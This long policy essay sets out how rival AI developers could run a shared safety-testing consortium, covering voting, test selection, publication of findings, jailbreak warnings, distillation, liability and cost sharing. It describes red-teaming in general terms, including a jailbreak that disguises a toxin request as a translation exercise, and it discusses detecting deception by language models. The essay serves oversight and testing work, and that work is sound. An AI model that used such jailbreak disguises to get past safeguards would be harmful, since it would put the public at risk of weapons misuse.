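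If votes are proportional to fees, the largest companies can control the body. Suppose one member pays $4 million, another pays $3 million and three pay $1 million each, and decisions need two-thirds of the votes. The two largest have 70% of the votes, so they can pass anything over the objections of the other three. The largest has 40%, so it can block any decision by itself. Smaller members soon notice this and stop making proposals or send junior people to meetings.

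Equal votes avoid this but give members a reason to recruit allies. Makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring recruited 230 people to join the National Fire Protection Association, a US standards body, and vote against a proposal to allow plastic pipe in its electrical code. The proposal failed by 394 votes to 390. A plastic-pipe maker later won an antitrust case, *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), that went to the Supreme Court.

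Only a few companies can build frontier models, so nobody could fill a consortium of developers with large numbers of allies. But some of these companies own stakes in others. Amazon and Google have invested billions in Anthropic. Microsoft, which has a large stake in OpenAI, agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic. If a consortium had the same six members as the Frontier Model Forum, three of the members voting on a matter about Anthropic would be its investors.

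Founders can require ordinary business to pass by both a majority of members and a majority weighted by fees. In the example, the two largest members would then need the support of at least one of the smaller three, and the smaller three could not spend the larger members' money without their agreement. Members should settle budgets, entry rules and the general plan of work by vote, but voting is a bad way to decide whether a finding is true.

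### Who picks the tests

Members who choose their own tests drift towards tests they pass, even without conspiring. Each member objects to tests it considers unfair to its own model, some of the objections are right, and after two years the hard tests are gone. The early sign is a proposal to retire or rewrite a test in the months after a member failed it.

In one arrangement, every member can propose tests, a committee of outside specialists chooses among them, and only the tester sees the hidden questions. The committee should not retire a test within six months of a model failing it unless it publishes a technical reason. A member that thinks a test is unfair can attach its objection to the result.

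Control over money can have the same effect as control over tests. The Forum's founding members and several charities set up the AI Safety Fund in 2023, and it has paid outsiders to build tests, including SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions about practical problems in virus research. At first the independent Meridian Institute ran the fund. When Meridian announced in June 2025 that it would close, the Forum began managing the fund directly and awarded the second round of grants that November. There is no sign that this changed who got the money. But a trade association with six developers on its board now decides which outside tests to pay for, and a fund with its own trustees would be better.

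The Standards Authority's most important choice of this kind may be its definition of "frontier". According to 李, the authority would set the standards and benchmarks that determine which models need assessment. If its founders control that definition, they decide which of their own and their rivals' models must be tested.

### Who can publish a bad result

Suppose a consortium has five members, A to E, and a common tester. E's latest model breaks into the imitation network in 60% of attempts, compared with about 15% for the other members' models. The model is already on sale, and E has had the agreed time to fix the problem. E says that the tester's tools inflated the score. Should the tester's report be published?

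Under a good rule, the report is published if the finding is sound and withheld if the tester has made a mistake. This illustration assumes that each of the other four members has a 70% chance of voting to publish a sound finding and a 40% chance of voting to publish a mistaken one. The second figure is so high because rivals have something to gain from embarrassing E. E always votes against publication. The independent panel has three people, each of whom judges correctly 90% of the time, and decides by majority.

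| Rule | Chance that a sound finding comes out | Chance that a mistaken finding comes out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All five must agree | 0% | 0% |
| Majority of all five | 65% | 18% |
| Majority, with E recused | 65% | 18% |
| Majority, with E recused, but one of the four has invested in E and always votes no | 34% | 6% |
| Majority, with E and its investor both recused | 78% | 35% |
| Independent panel of three | 97% | 3% |

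If decisions must be unanimous, E can block one without giving any argument. Everybody knows this in advance, so the tester has little reason to write a blunt report.

In a five-member body, recusal, where the member concerned does not vote, makes no difference. A majority of five is three votes and so is a majority of four, so three of E's four rivals must vote yes whether E votes no or is recused. Recusal does matter in a body with an even number of members. With six members, if E votes against publication, four of the other five must vote yes, and a sound finding is published 53% of the time. If E is recused, three votes are enough, and the figure rises to 84%. The chance of publishing a mistaken finding also rises, from 9% to 32%, because the remaining voters are all competitors.

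The table probably makes majority voting look better than it is, because members' votes are not independent. Suppose publishing a finding costs the named company $10 million in sales, of which $8 million goes to the other members and $2 million goes to companies outside the consortium or disappears. If findings fall equally on all five members over the years, publishing costs each member an average of $0.4 million per finding. All five do better if they quietly vote against publishing findings about each other. The long relationship that makes honest testing possible also lets members suppress findings this way, and only customers and the public lose by it.

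The panel's advantage depends on its independence. Panellists who need the developers' votes to be reappointed may hesitate to publish a sound finding. If each has a 60% chance of voting to publish, the panel will publish a sound finding 65% of the time, no better than when the rivals vote. Panellists should therefore serve one long, non-renewable term and agree not to work for a member developer for some time afterwards. They should also have a budget that the developers cannot cut mid-term.

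If the panel has not decided within 30 days, the report should be published with E's objection attached, so that delay does not work as a veto. Results are more often delayed or softened than suppressed outright. A founder can spot delay by comparing how long good and bad results take to appear, and softening by keeping the tester's first drafts so that an outsider can compare them with the published versions.

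### What happens to a member that ignores a finding

A consortium's by-laws usually allow members to expel a developer, but members usually avoid doing so. Expelling a developer with a dangerous model ends the testing of that model, loses the group that developer's share of the fees, and makes the whole group look bad. Members therefore keep extending the deadline for fixing the flaw. A second extension for the same flaw is an early sign that they are avoiding expulsion, and the by-laws could require the tester to report it to the outside directors.

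Smaller steps are easier to use:

1. The tester sends the finding to the member and sets a date for a reply.
2. If the member does not answer, the finding goes to the independent committee of its own board. The companies that signed the White House accord have already promised to have one, and according to the article *Trump's AI Accord*, it must make sure that the company fixes the problems auditors find.
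3. The member loses its vote and its access to new shared tests, but the tester goes on testing its models.
4. The panel publishes that the member has not dealt with a serious finding.
5. The member may no longer refer to the consortium in its marketing, and only then do the others consider expulsion.

Fines work for small duties. A $5 million deposit may persuade a company to answer letters and repair a filter, but it will not persuade the company to delay a launch if each month of delay costs $200 million in sales.

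Any further enforcement would have to come from an outside authority. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* raises the possibility of enforcing voluntary commitments through the Federal Trade Commission, which could punish laboratories that break their public promises. A consortium could then ask every member to promise publicly that it will fix or answer serious findings within a set time. This enforcement would be indirect. The agency would have to choose to bring a case, and a member could word its promise too vaguely for a breach to be clear.

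David Robinson, who had recently resigned from a leading role on OpenAI's safety team, called the accord "no substitute for hard law" in the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls* (2026). The evidence so far supports him. Several bipartisan bills in Congress would require independent audits, pre-release evaluations, or ways of shutting down dangerous systems, but none had passed by late November, according to Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's summary of the rules. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. Piper Alderman reported that Australia plans a new regulator with "significant penalties" and technical help from its AI Safety Institute, but the government has yet to draft the law.

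Founders can include a referral clause. If a member ignores a serious finding, the clause allows the tester to send the report, without a vote, to a regulator with authority over that member.

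## Sharing findings without giving away secrets

The tester holds confidential material from the first day of a test, whatever a panel later decides to publish. Members will want to see some of it, but sharing any kind of this material exposes someone.

| What testing produces | Who gains if members share it | Who is exposed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test questions | Members who would otherwise write their own; outsiders who want to check that the test is fair | Everyone who relies on the test, because developers can train towards it; the public, if weapons questions reach an attacker |
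| Transcripts | Testers who want to check a grader's mistakes or compare this year's model with last year's | The tested model's developer, because a rival can study the answers or train on them |
| Scores | Customers, regulators, and members who want to know how they compare | The developer with the worst score, and any developer whose unreleased model has a revealing one |
| Weaknesses found | Every developer whose model has the same weakness | The users of any model that still has it, and its developer |
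| Fixes | Developers that have not yet solved the problem | The developer that paid for the fix, and its users if the description helps attackers get round it |

Weaknesses are the most valuable of these to share. Suppose one of five developers finds a jailbreak that works on all five models, and each of the other four has a 30% chance of finding it in any month. On average, the last of the four would find it after about six months, but a warning could reach them all the same day. The warning has to describe the jailbreak, but it can leave out scores, transcripts and model names.

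### What the Frontier Model Forum's members exchange

Rival developers already have a channel for warnings. In March 2025 all the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an information-sharing agreement. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, it covers three categories:

- Vulnerabilities are flaws that compromise a model's safety, security or intended function. Examples are jailbreaks and data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful material in the training data.
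- Threats are attempts to manipulate a model or gain unauthorised access to it. Members can share who is attacking, by what route, and what signs to look for.
- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons, offensive hacking, or acting autonomously.

The agreement lets members share information in these categories but does not require them to. At first it covered only the Forum's own members. The Forum spent about a year working out the agreement's scope with the companies' experts and lawyers.

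Members also accept limits on how they use the information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, all related to safety or security, including improving safeguards, designing evaluations and preparing for incidents. The brief argues that a narrow scope brings together the teams who build the fixes and reduces the number of low-value reports they receive.

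Public accounts of the results are short. The members have shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026. They have also used the agreement to develop guidance and evaluation datasets for "dual-use" prompts, which could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose. In May the Forum said that the exchange had led to concrete improvements at member firms. It plans to try sharing with other frontier developers and to explore sharing with governments.

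None of these accounts gives the number of warnings, names a company that sent one, or describes a flaw that a member fixed as a result, so an outsider cannot tell whether members exchange warnings every day or a few times a year. A voluntary exchange also lets a member receive warnings and send none, and these accounts would not reveal it. A testing consortium could publish the total number of warnings, the number of members that sent at least one, and the median time to a fix without helping an attacker or a rival.

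Members also use the Forum to counter distillation by outsiders. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reported in April 2026 that the three companies were sharing information to detect users who violate a model's terms by extracting its answers. OpenAI confirmed this, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment. People familiar with the exchange said it remained limited because the companies were unsure what antitrust law allowed.

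In February, Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its models. OpenAI accused Moonshot of the same in September (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). Neither accusation shows whether the exchange has helped.

Distillation fits the Forum's "threats" category, and the companies have a safety argument for sharing information about it, because a copied model may lack the original's safeguards. But sharing it also protects their sales. An agreement among members to cut off a named customer would be especially risky, because a court could treat it as a group boycott. A consortium should keep its work on distillation separate from its safety warnings, so that a legal challenge to one does not halt the other.

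### The terms of the METR and Redwood pilot

An evaluator inside a company sees more than it would include in any warning, so its contract has to specify what it may disclose. METR and Redwood Research tried one such arrangement at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026, and CNA reported the terms. In November, Transluce published the terms of its own six-week pilot in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

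| Term | METR and Redwood, July–August 2026 | Transluce, from early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Staff | One researcher from each, accompanied on site | Staff whom OpenAI approves beforehand |
| Devices | OpenAI's, which "never left the premises" | OpenAI's, on site |
| Access | Internal code, documentation and some technical staff | A handful of models, selected tests, many past transcripts and safety documents |
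| Full findings | OpenAI received a 61-page report | The safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives an unredacted copy |
| Public findings | A broad summary | Transluce's own report, without results on internal-only models |
| Redactions | OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had | OpenAI may request redactions, and Transluce may say if they meaningfully affected its conclusions |

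The summer terms protected OpenAI's secrets well but gave readers little information. Because the evaluators could not disclose redactions, readers of the summary cannot know whether anything was removed. OpenAI said it had since patched the problems affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this. They expected more transparency in future exercises, and the November terms do provide for more. Transluce will also publish which requests for more access OpenAI granted and which it refused.

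A developer can review a report without distorting it. METR (2025) assessed two OpenAI releases and said that it had not changed its conclusions during OpenAI's review of either report. In the second review, OpenAI asked METR to remove a reference to a confidential draft. METR could disclose that edit, so readers could judge how much it mattered. METR made a similar disclosure with its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, saying that it had worked under a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post.

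A consortium could require every tester to publish a standard statement that, apart from noted exceptions, no redacted information was important to its conclusions, or to explain why it cannot. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, included such a statement. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits "meta-transparency". Without that right, readers depend on what a developer chooses to report. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it included outside testers' findings in its own system cards "where possible and relevant".

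### Safeguards and what they cost

A ban on keeping data, like the one in the unfinished agreement between OpenAI and Anthropic, leaves the tester without evidence in a dispute. If the two sides do not want a third party to hold the transcripts, they can use digital fingerprints. A fingerprint is a short code computed from a file, and the code changes if anyone alters even one character of the file. The developer keeps the transcripts and the tester keeps only their fingerprints. In a dispute, the developer produces the files and the tester checks them against the fingerprints. If the developer has lost the files, it would have to accept the tester's account.

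Limits on use, like the Forum's nine purposes, are easy to write but hard to enforce. A researcher who has read a rival's transcripts cannot forget them when she returns to building models. Members could keep such researchers off model training for several months. But those researchers have also just learned what their own company's tests miss, so a long ban would lose part of the benefit of shared testing. They could write the new tests while others do the training.

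The tester keeps sealed test sets and does not show members the questions. This keeps the scores meaningful but also hides bad questions, so the tester should open each set to members after retiring it. The developer could still see the questions, because they pass through its servers. It can agree not to record them, but then it cannot see whether someone is misusing a version of its model without safeguards. As a compromise, the developer can store the records in a locked archive that only security staff can open, and notify the tester whenever they do.

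Naming the people who may receive a finding reduces the chance of a leak. If each recipient has a 1% chance of leaking it in a year, the chance of at least one leak is about 5% with five recipients and 45% with sixty. But a list of five may leave out the engineer who could fix the flaw, so the developer's contact should be able to add names and keep a record of them.

Written lists also protect employees. According to thezvi, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately during an outside collaboration on safety. Staff who do not know what they may tell a tester will probably tell them very little. OpenAI's pilot with Apollo has a list of pre-approved staff. If anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, NPR reported. This rule protects secrets, but it would also discourage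 employees from reporting a manager. A consortium should have a separate confidential route for such reports, perhaps to its outside directors.

Graded labels tell recipients how far they may pass something on. The Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center, through which banks and other financial firms warn each other about attacks, uses the Traffic Light Protocol. The current version of the protocol has these labels, and a testing consortium could adapt them as follows:

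| Label | Who may see the information | Possible use in a testing consortium |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Red | Only the individuals who receive it | Exact prompts that defeat a model's safeguards |
| Amber+Strict | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know | The full report on one developer's model |
| Amber | The same people, and clients who need to know | Warnings for companies that build products on a member's model |
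| Green | The wider professional community, but not the public | Defensive advice and retired questions that carry little risk |
| Clear | Anyone | Published findings |

These labels work only if recipients respect them. Senders also tend to choose labels that are too strict, because nobody blames them for caution. Members could make Amber+Strict the default and have each label become one level less strict after 90 days unless the sender gives a reason to keep it.

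A deadline for publication stops a developer from keeping a finding secret indefinitely. According to Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026), OpenAI's September principles for outside assessments would give developers time to fix problems before publication. A consortium needs to specify how long. Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in other companies' software, normally allows 90 days. OpenAI and Anthropic replaced their top models faster than that in 2026. With a 90-day deadline, customers would usually learn about a flaw after the developer had replaced the model.

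A deadline can also make the details of a flaw public before anyone has fixed it. OpenAI first reports flaws in other companies' software privately, unless the details require otherwise. For AI models, the tester can publish what kind of danger it found and how often the attack worked, while keeping the prompts at Red.

### When a tester could copy the model

A developer that tests a rival ends up holding material for distillation, whatever its intentions, because transcripts pair questions with a strong model's answers.

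Distillation may need few examples to be useful. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained an open model further on 1,000 questions, with reasoning and answers from a Google model. With a method for making it think longer, the resulting model beat OpenAI's o1-preview on competition mathematics. The open model already knew a lot of mathematics, so the examples probably taught it to use what it knew. Anthropic scored a similar number of conversations, roughly 1,250, in its 2025 exercise with OpenAI, but most were about misbehaviour and would have taught a model little of commercial use. Tests of coding and hacking are more worrying, because a successful transcript shows how to do a hard task well.

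Ordinary defences against distillation work badly in shared safety testing. They look for large numbers of unusual requests, and safety tests produce those too. The developer therefore has to exempt the tester from its detection system, and a dishonest tester could use the exemption to distil the model. To reduce this risk, the two sides can agree in advance on a limit to the number of runs. A test with 40 tasks and 50 attempts at each needs 2,000 runs, and the developer could ask questions if the number went much higher.

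Withholding a model's private reasoning from rivals is the strongest protection, but it seriously weakens testing because the reasoning is often where a tester would notice deception. A shared tester that trains no models of its own can read the reasoning with much less commercial risk, although its staff might later join a developer. OpenAI's November protocols for embedded assessors included cooling-off periods and disclosure of conflicts of interest.

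Some copying would be accidental. For example, an employee might save the transcripts to a shared drive whose contents are collected for training months later. To detect this, testers can add a canary string, a long random code, to every file. If a rival's next model can complete the code, the files have probably entered its training data. This method won't detect deliberate copying, because the copier will remove the code first.

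The permitted uses also need careful wording. The Forum lets recipients create synthetic data for training a model to close known safety gaps. A testing contract should let developers train on a jailbreak that a rival reported, since that is the purpose of the exchange, but not on the rival model's answers to it, which would come close to distillation.

### Liability after a warning

A developer may not want a rival to warn it in writing. Suppose Anthropic told OpenAI that OpenAI's new model gave dangerous medical advice, OpenAI released it anyway, and the advice injured a customer. A written warning would help the customer prove that OpenAI knew about the danger. Ehsan guessed that fear of creating such evidence was one reason the 2026 deal stalled.

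US courts do not appear to have decided a case like this about an AI model, but older cases suggest how they might rule. In an ordinary negligence claim, the injured person must show that the company failed to take reasonable care against a harm it could have foreseen. A written warning makes it easy to prove that the company could have foreseen the harm, and it can also increase the award. Section 3294 of California's Civil Code allows punitive damages, which go beyond compensation, for despicable conduct with "willful and conscious disregard" for the safety of others. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), a California appeals court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages over a fire in a Ford Pinto. Ford's own crash tests had revealed the weakness of the fuel system before the car went on sale.

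Patent law has an example where the letter came from another company. Halo Electronics wrote to Pulse Electronics twice in 2002, offering to license its patents. One of Pulse's engineers decided that the patents were invalid, and Pulse kept selling its products. In *Halo v. Pulse* (2016), the Supreme Court made it easier for patent owners to win up to triple damages. It also held that a company's culpability depends on what it knew when it acted, so a defence that its lawyers think of later may not help. Safety claims follow different rules, but the developer would similarly need to have a good reason on record when it released the model.

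A letter warning a developer of a flaw can greatly increase its expected legal costs. Suppose, using invented figures, that a flaw causes $20 million of harm. If the developer had no warning, it might have a 30% chance of losing in court, for an expected cost of $6 million. If it ignored a warning, the chance might rise to 70% and the court might double the award, for an expected cost of $28 million. The developer would then have good reason to fix a flaw once it received a letter, but equally good reason to avoid tests that could lead to one.

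Refusing to be tested does not protect a developer from liability either. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs without working radios missed the weather warnings and lost their barges in a storm off the American coast. An appeals court held the tug owner liable although most of the industry did not yet carry radios. If shared testing becomes cheap and common, an injured customer could similarly argue that a careful developer would have joined.

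Founders can reduce the problem but not remove it:

- The developer answers every serious warning in writing, either with a fix or with evidence that the warning is wrong. A reasoned reply is good evidence of care.
- The warnings come from a common tester in a standard form. The developer still has notice of the danger, but nobody can dismiss the warning as a competitor's tactic.
- Lawyers can supervise an investigation so that some of their communications stay privileged. This protects less than it seems to, because the Supreme Court held in *Upjohn v. United States* (1981) that the privilege does not cover the underlying facts.
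- Congress could pass a limited protection. Its 2015 law on cybersecurity information stated that receiving a threat indicator under the Act did not create a duty to warn or act.

The protection in the last item should cover only receiving a warning. Extending it to a decision to release a model with a known, serious flaw would remove the best reason to fix the flaw. Governments can also use a history of known problems against a company. When California sued OpenAI in November 2026, the state's attorney general said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro.

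### One finding from discovery to publication

Suppose the five members of a consortium share a tester. The tester finds that developer B's model, already on sale, gives detailed help with a toxin in 18 of 20 attempts when the request is disguised as a translation exercise. The times below are suggestions, counted from the day of discovery.

| Time | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| Day 0 | The tester repeats the attack to rule out a fluke, saves fingerprints of the transcripts and labels the prompts Red |
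| Day 1 | The tester calls B's named contacts and sends them the evidence; B's lawyers check whether any law requires a report |
| Day 3 | The tester tries the same disguise on the other four members' models and gives each developer its own result |
| Day 4 | All members receive a description of the trick, labelled Amber+Strict, without scores or names |
| Day 7 | B puts a temporary filter in place or explains in writing why it has not; the tester tries to get round the filter |
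| Day 30 | B's time for a lasting fix runs out; the tester retests, and the independent panel receives the draft report |
| Day 37 | B's time to request redactions runs out; each request needs a reason |
| Day 45 | The tester publishes, if B and the panel raise no objection |
| Day 60 | The panel's 30 days run out, and the tester publishes with B's objection attached |

The legal check comes early because some reporting deadlines are short. California's SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. A jailbreak that a tester finds in the lab would probably not count, because the law's definition focuses on actual harm and loss of control. The Frontier Model Forum warns that companies will share less if taking part in an exchange can trigger a duty to report, so members should agree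 in advance which findings they think the law covers.

The retest on day 30 needs many more attempts than the original test. If the attack fails 20 times out of 20, the true success rate could still be as high as 14%. After 300 failures in a row, the tester can be fairly confident that the rate is below about 1%. The tester should also disguise the attack in new ways, since B may have blocked only the wording it saw.

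The published report would name B's model and the kind of danger, and give the success rates before and after the fix and how many days B took to fix the problem. It would also state whether redactions affected the conclusions. The prompts would stay secret, because the same disguise may still work on models from developers outside the consortium. By day 7, the tester should privately warn any of those developers that have a contact who can receive the details safely.

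The timetable should change in two situations. If criminals are already using the trick, B should install a filter within 48 hours, and the other members should get their warning on day 1. If a lasting fix means retraining the model, the panel could grant one 30-day extension, as long as the filter keeps working and the tester publishes a notice that a serious finding is still open. Releasing a new version should not reset the deadline unless the tester confirms that the flaw is gone.

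## Dividing the cost

A testing consortium has fixed costs and per-version costs. The fixed costs cover test development, secure systems and permanent staff, and they stay much the same whether members release five models a year or thirty. The per-version costs, mainly computing and experts' time, rise with every release. If both kinds are split the same way, members with few releases subsidize those with many.

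### What testing costs

The AI Safety Fund's grants give a rough idea of what it costs to build tests. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the fund gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 in its second. Grants therefore averaged about $330,000 in the first round and $470,000 in the second, though some paid for safeguards or research instead of tests.

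Harder tests can cost far more. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, described a request for a hacking test in which models must find unpublished flaws in real software. He said he would have to buy the flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. Twenty such tasks would cost $1 million to $2 million. Each task would lose much of its value once its flaw became public, because a model could then look it up.

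The computing cost of running a test is easier to find. The article *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) collects many published prices. The table also uses *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) for the first two rows and *EarlyEval* (2026) for the third.

| Test | Computing cost |
| --- | --- |
| Cybench (hacking exercises), one pass, April 2025 prices | $197 on GPT-4.5, $1.57 on DeepSeek-R1 |
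| GAIA Level 3 (the hardest part of a test for AI assistants), one pass, April 2025 prices | $1,265 on GPT-4.5, $9 on DeepSeek-R1 |
| SWE-bench Multimodal (software engineering), one pass | More than $2,200 on the most expensive of three frontier models |
| PaperBench (reproducing 20 research papers), one pass | About $9,500 |
| Nine tests on nine models, one pass each | About $40,000 |
| The same nine tests and nine models, eight passes each | About $320,000 |

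The last two rows work out to about $4,400 per model for one pass and $36,000 for eight. Testers need repeated passes because one success may be luck. In one customer-service test, an agent's success rate can fall from 60% on a single attempt to 25% when it must succeed eight times in a row.

Experts usually cost more than computing. METR spent three weeks testing GPT-5, according to miclchen. If a team of six worked that long and each person cost $400,000 a year in pay and overheads, one test would cost about $138,000 in staff time, or $174,000 with $36,000 of computing. Microsoft's red team used more than 70 experts on the same model. Even if each worked for only a week, their time would cost about $540,000 at the same rate.

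*The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the average price of running one popular coding test had stayed roughly constant, though it had risen to thousands of dollars for some models. Developers can shrink question-and-answer tests by a factor of 100 or more and still rank models in nearly the same order, but they can shrink tests of agents by a factor of only 2 to 3.5.

*PACE* (2026) offers a bigger saving by predicting a model's scores on agent tests from its answers to cheaper tests, for less than 1% of the cost of running the agent tests in full. Its average error was under 4%, and it ranked pairs of models correctly about 85% of the time. This could help with delta tests, but the method learns from existing models, so it is probably least reliable when a new model can do something they could not.

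At these rates, the 61 team-weeks estimated earlier for the three largest developers' 2026 releases would cost about $2.8 million in staff time. Eight passes on each of the 14 top models would add about $0.5 million. The Frontier Model Forum, which is funded by members' fees, had operating revenue of $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. Its entire 2025 revenue would not have covered this testing, even if every test had already been built.

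These sums are small for the largest developers, since training a frontier model costs $50 million to $100 million by the article's estimate. Their disputes over shares will mostly be about fairness and control. A small developer or an outside evaluator may not be able to afford to take part.

### Four ways to divide the fixed cost

Suppose three developers, A, B and C, want to share the fixed cost of testing. A makes a chatbot with modest abilities and could build the tests it needs for $2 million a year. B's model is also good at hacking, so B would need $5 million of tests. C's model raises every danger the developers know about, so C would need $10 million of tests. C's programme includes everything A and B need, so the three can share it for $10 million a year instead of spending $17 million separately.

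A member will leave if its share exceeds its stand-alone cost. The table shows what each would pay, in millions of dollars.

| Rule | A | B | C | Who would do better alone? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stand-alone cost | 2 | 5 | 10 | |
| Equal shares | 3.33 | 3.33 | 3.33 | A |
| Charge per test, four releases each | 3.33 | 3.33 | 3.33 | A |
| Charge per test, if B makes eight releases | 2.50 | 5.00 | 2.50 | A, while B saves nothing |
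| Shares by revenue of 10%, 30% and 60% | 1.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 | Nobody |
| Shapley shares | 0.67 | 2.17 | 7.17 | Nobody |

Equal shares are simple, but A would pay $1.33 million more than it would by testing alone, so it would leave. B and C would then pay $5 million each. That is exactly B's stand-alone cost, so a small irritation could make B leave too.

Recovering the fixed cost through a charge per test has the same problem, and it also penalises frequent releases. If B makes eight releases and the others make four each, B pays half the cost of the test library, even though the library would cost the same if B released nothing.

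Shares by revenue work here because the developers with more revenue happen to need more testing. If A earned 30% of the revenue, its share would be $3 million and it would leave. A and B could also leave together and build everything they need for $5 million, so their combined share of revenue has to stay below 50%. Members should count only revenue from AI models. Otherwise a group like the Forum would charge Amazon for its sales of household goods. SEMATECH similarly based its dues on chip sales, with a minimum and a maximum. Revenue figures are commercially sensitive, so an outside accountant should collect them and put each member in a broad band.

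Under Shapley shares, named after the economist Lloyd Shapley, each member pays the average cost it adds over all the orders in which the members could join. With three members there are six orders.

| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, B, C | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| A, C, B | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| C, A, B | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 0 | 10 |
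| Average | 0.67 | 2.17 | 7.17 |

When each programme contains the smaller ones, a quicker method gives the same answer. All three members use the first $2 million of tests, so they split it three ways. B and C split the next $3 million, and C pays the last $5 million alone. If A also needed $0.5 million of tests that nobody else used, A alone would pay for them. Under the rule, no member pays more than its stand-alone cost, because each pays at most the full price of the tests it needs.

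The weakness of Shapley shares is that they depend on estimates of each member's testing needs. If B claimed to need only $2 million of tests, its share would fall from $2.17 million to $0.67 million and C's would rise to $8.67 million. The tester should therefore make the estimates. C would still prefer shares by revenue, under which it pays $6 million, and paying most of the bill gives it some bargaining power. Both rules leave every member better off than it would be alone, so the choice between them can be negotiated. Shapley shares are safer if members' revenues might stop matching their testing needs.

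### Adding a charge for each release

Members can divide the fixed cost by one of these rules and pay for each test separately. Suppose each release costs $0.2 million to test, which is the estimate above rounded up. The next table shows total payments in millions of dollars when each member makes four releases a year, and when B makes eight.

| Arrangement | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
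| Shapley shares plus a charge per release, four each | 1.47 | 2.97 | 7.97 |
| The same, if B makes eight | 1.47 | 3.77 | 7.97 |
| Revenue shares plus a charge per release, four each | 1.80 | 3.80 | 6.80 |
| The same, if B makes eight | 1.80 | 4.60 | 6.80 |
| Everything by revenue, four each | 1.24 | 3.72 | 7.44 |
| The same, if B makes eight | 1.32 | 3.96 | 7.92 |

B's four extra releases cost $0.8 million to test. If the consortium charges per release, B pays all of it. If the members split all costs in proportion to revenue, B pays $0.24 million, C pays $0.48 million and A pays $0.08 million. C then has a reason to complain whenever B updates its model, even though the consortium exists to test models frequently.

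The charge for each test should reflect its cost. Running GAIA Level 3 cost more than 130 times as much on GPT-4.5 as on DeepSeek-R1, so a flat fee would make developers whose models are cheap to test subsidize those whose models are expensive to test.

A tester that catches one in three undeclared updates would have to charge at least three times the normal fee for each one it catches to deter members from hiding updates to avoid the fee. A gentler solution is to pay for delta tests out of the annual dues and charge only for full tests. Members would then want to describe every update as minor, but the tester can overrule them.

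### Paying in kind

Some members would rather contribute staff, computers or tests than money. The AI Alliance, which promotes open AI development, has a non-profit arm that is free to join but expects members to give time, talent or assets to at least one project. Its separate industry association charges companies annual dues, which for an "anchor member" are $75,000 and include a seat on a steering committee. A testing body should copy the first arrangement but not the second, because a developer should not be able to buy influence over which tests its model faces.

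The main difficulty is valuing contributions other than cash. Suppose C offers $2 million of credits for its models in place of part of its dues. The tester needs those credits only to test C's models, and would use about $144,000 worth on four releases at $36,000 each. The credits may also cost C much less than their list price. The consortium should value a contribution at what the tester would otherwise have spent, and accept only what the tester asks for. The same rule applies to borrowed staff, who should not test their own employer's models.

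Access to a member's model should not count as a gift, because the tester cannot work without it. Testers told Axios that they often have to share a single connection with other testers and reach its usage limit before they finish.

A member that wants to limit access might offer the tester more computing power instead. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how well computing power can replace access. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied each auditor's size, the number of queries it could make, and how much of a model's internal workings it could see.

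- To measure whether a model treated two groups differently, more queries and a larger auditor helped more than deeper access.
- To detect a developer that passed off a model's answer to one input as its answer to another, access was decisive.
- To detect lies by four large language models, the first step into the model's internals mattered most, while more queries and a larger auditor helped modestly.

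So a member could make up for limited access in some tests, but not in those where the tester needs to know whether the member is tampering with the evidence. The first two experiments used small classifiers built for the study, so the exact trade-offs they measured will not carry over to frontier models.

### Free riders

Once a consortium publishes a test, developers that paid nothing can use it too. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, which the AI Safety Fund helped pay for, is now available to safety teams, regulators and academic researchers. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* lists only four AI developers among the fund's supporters, and they are the Forum's four founders.

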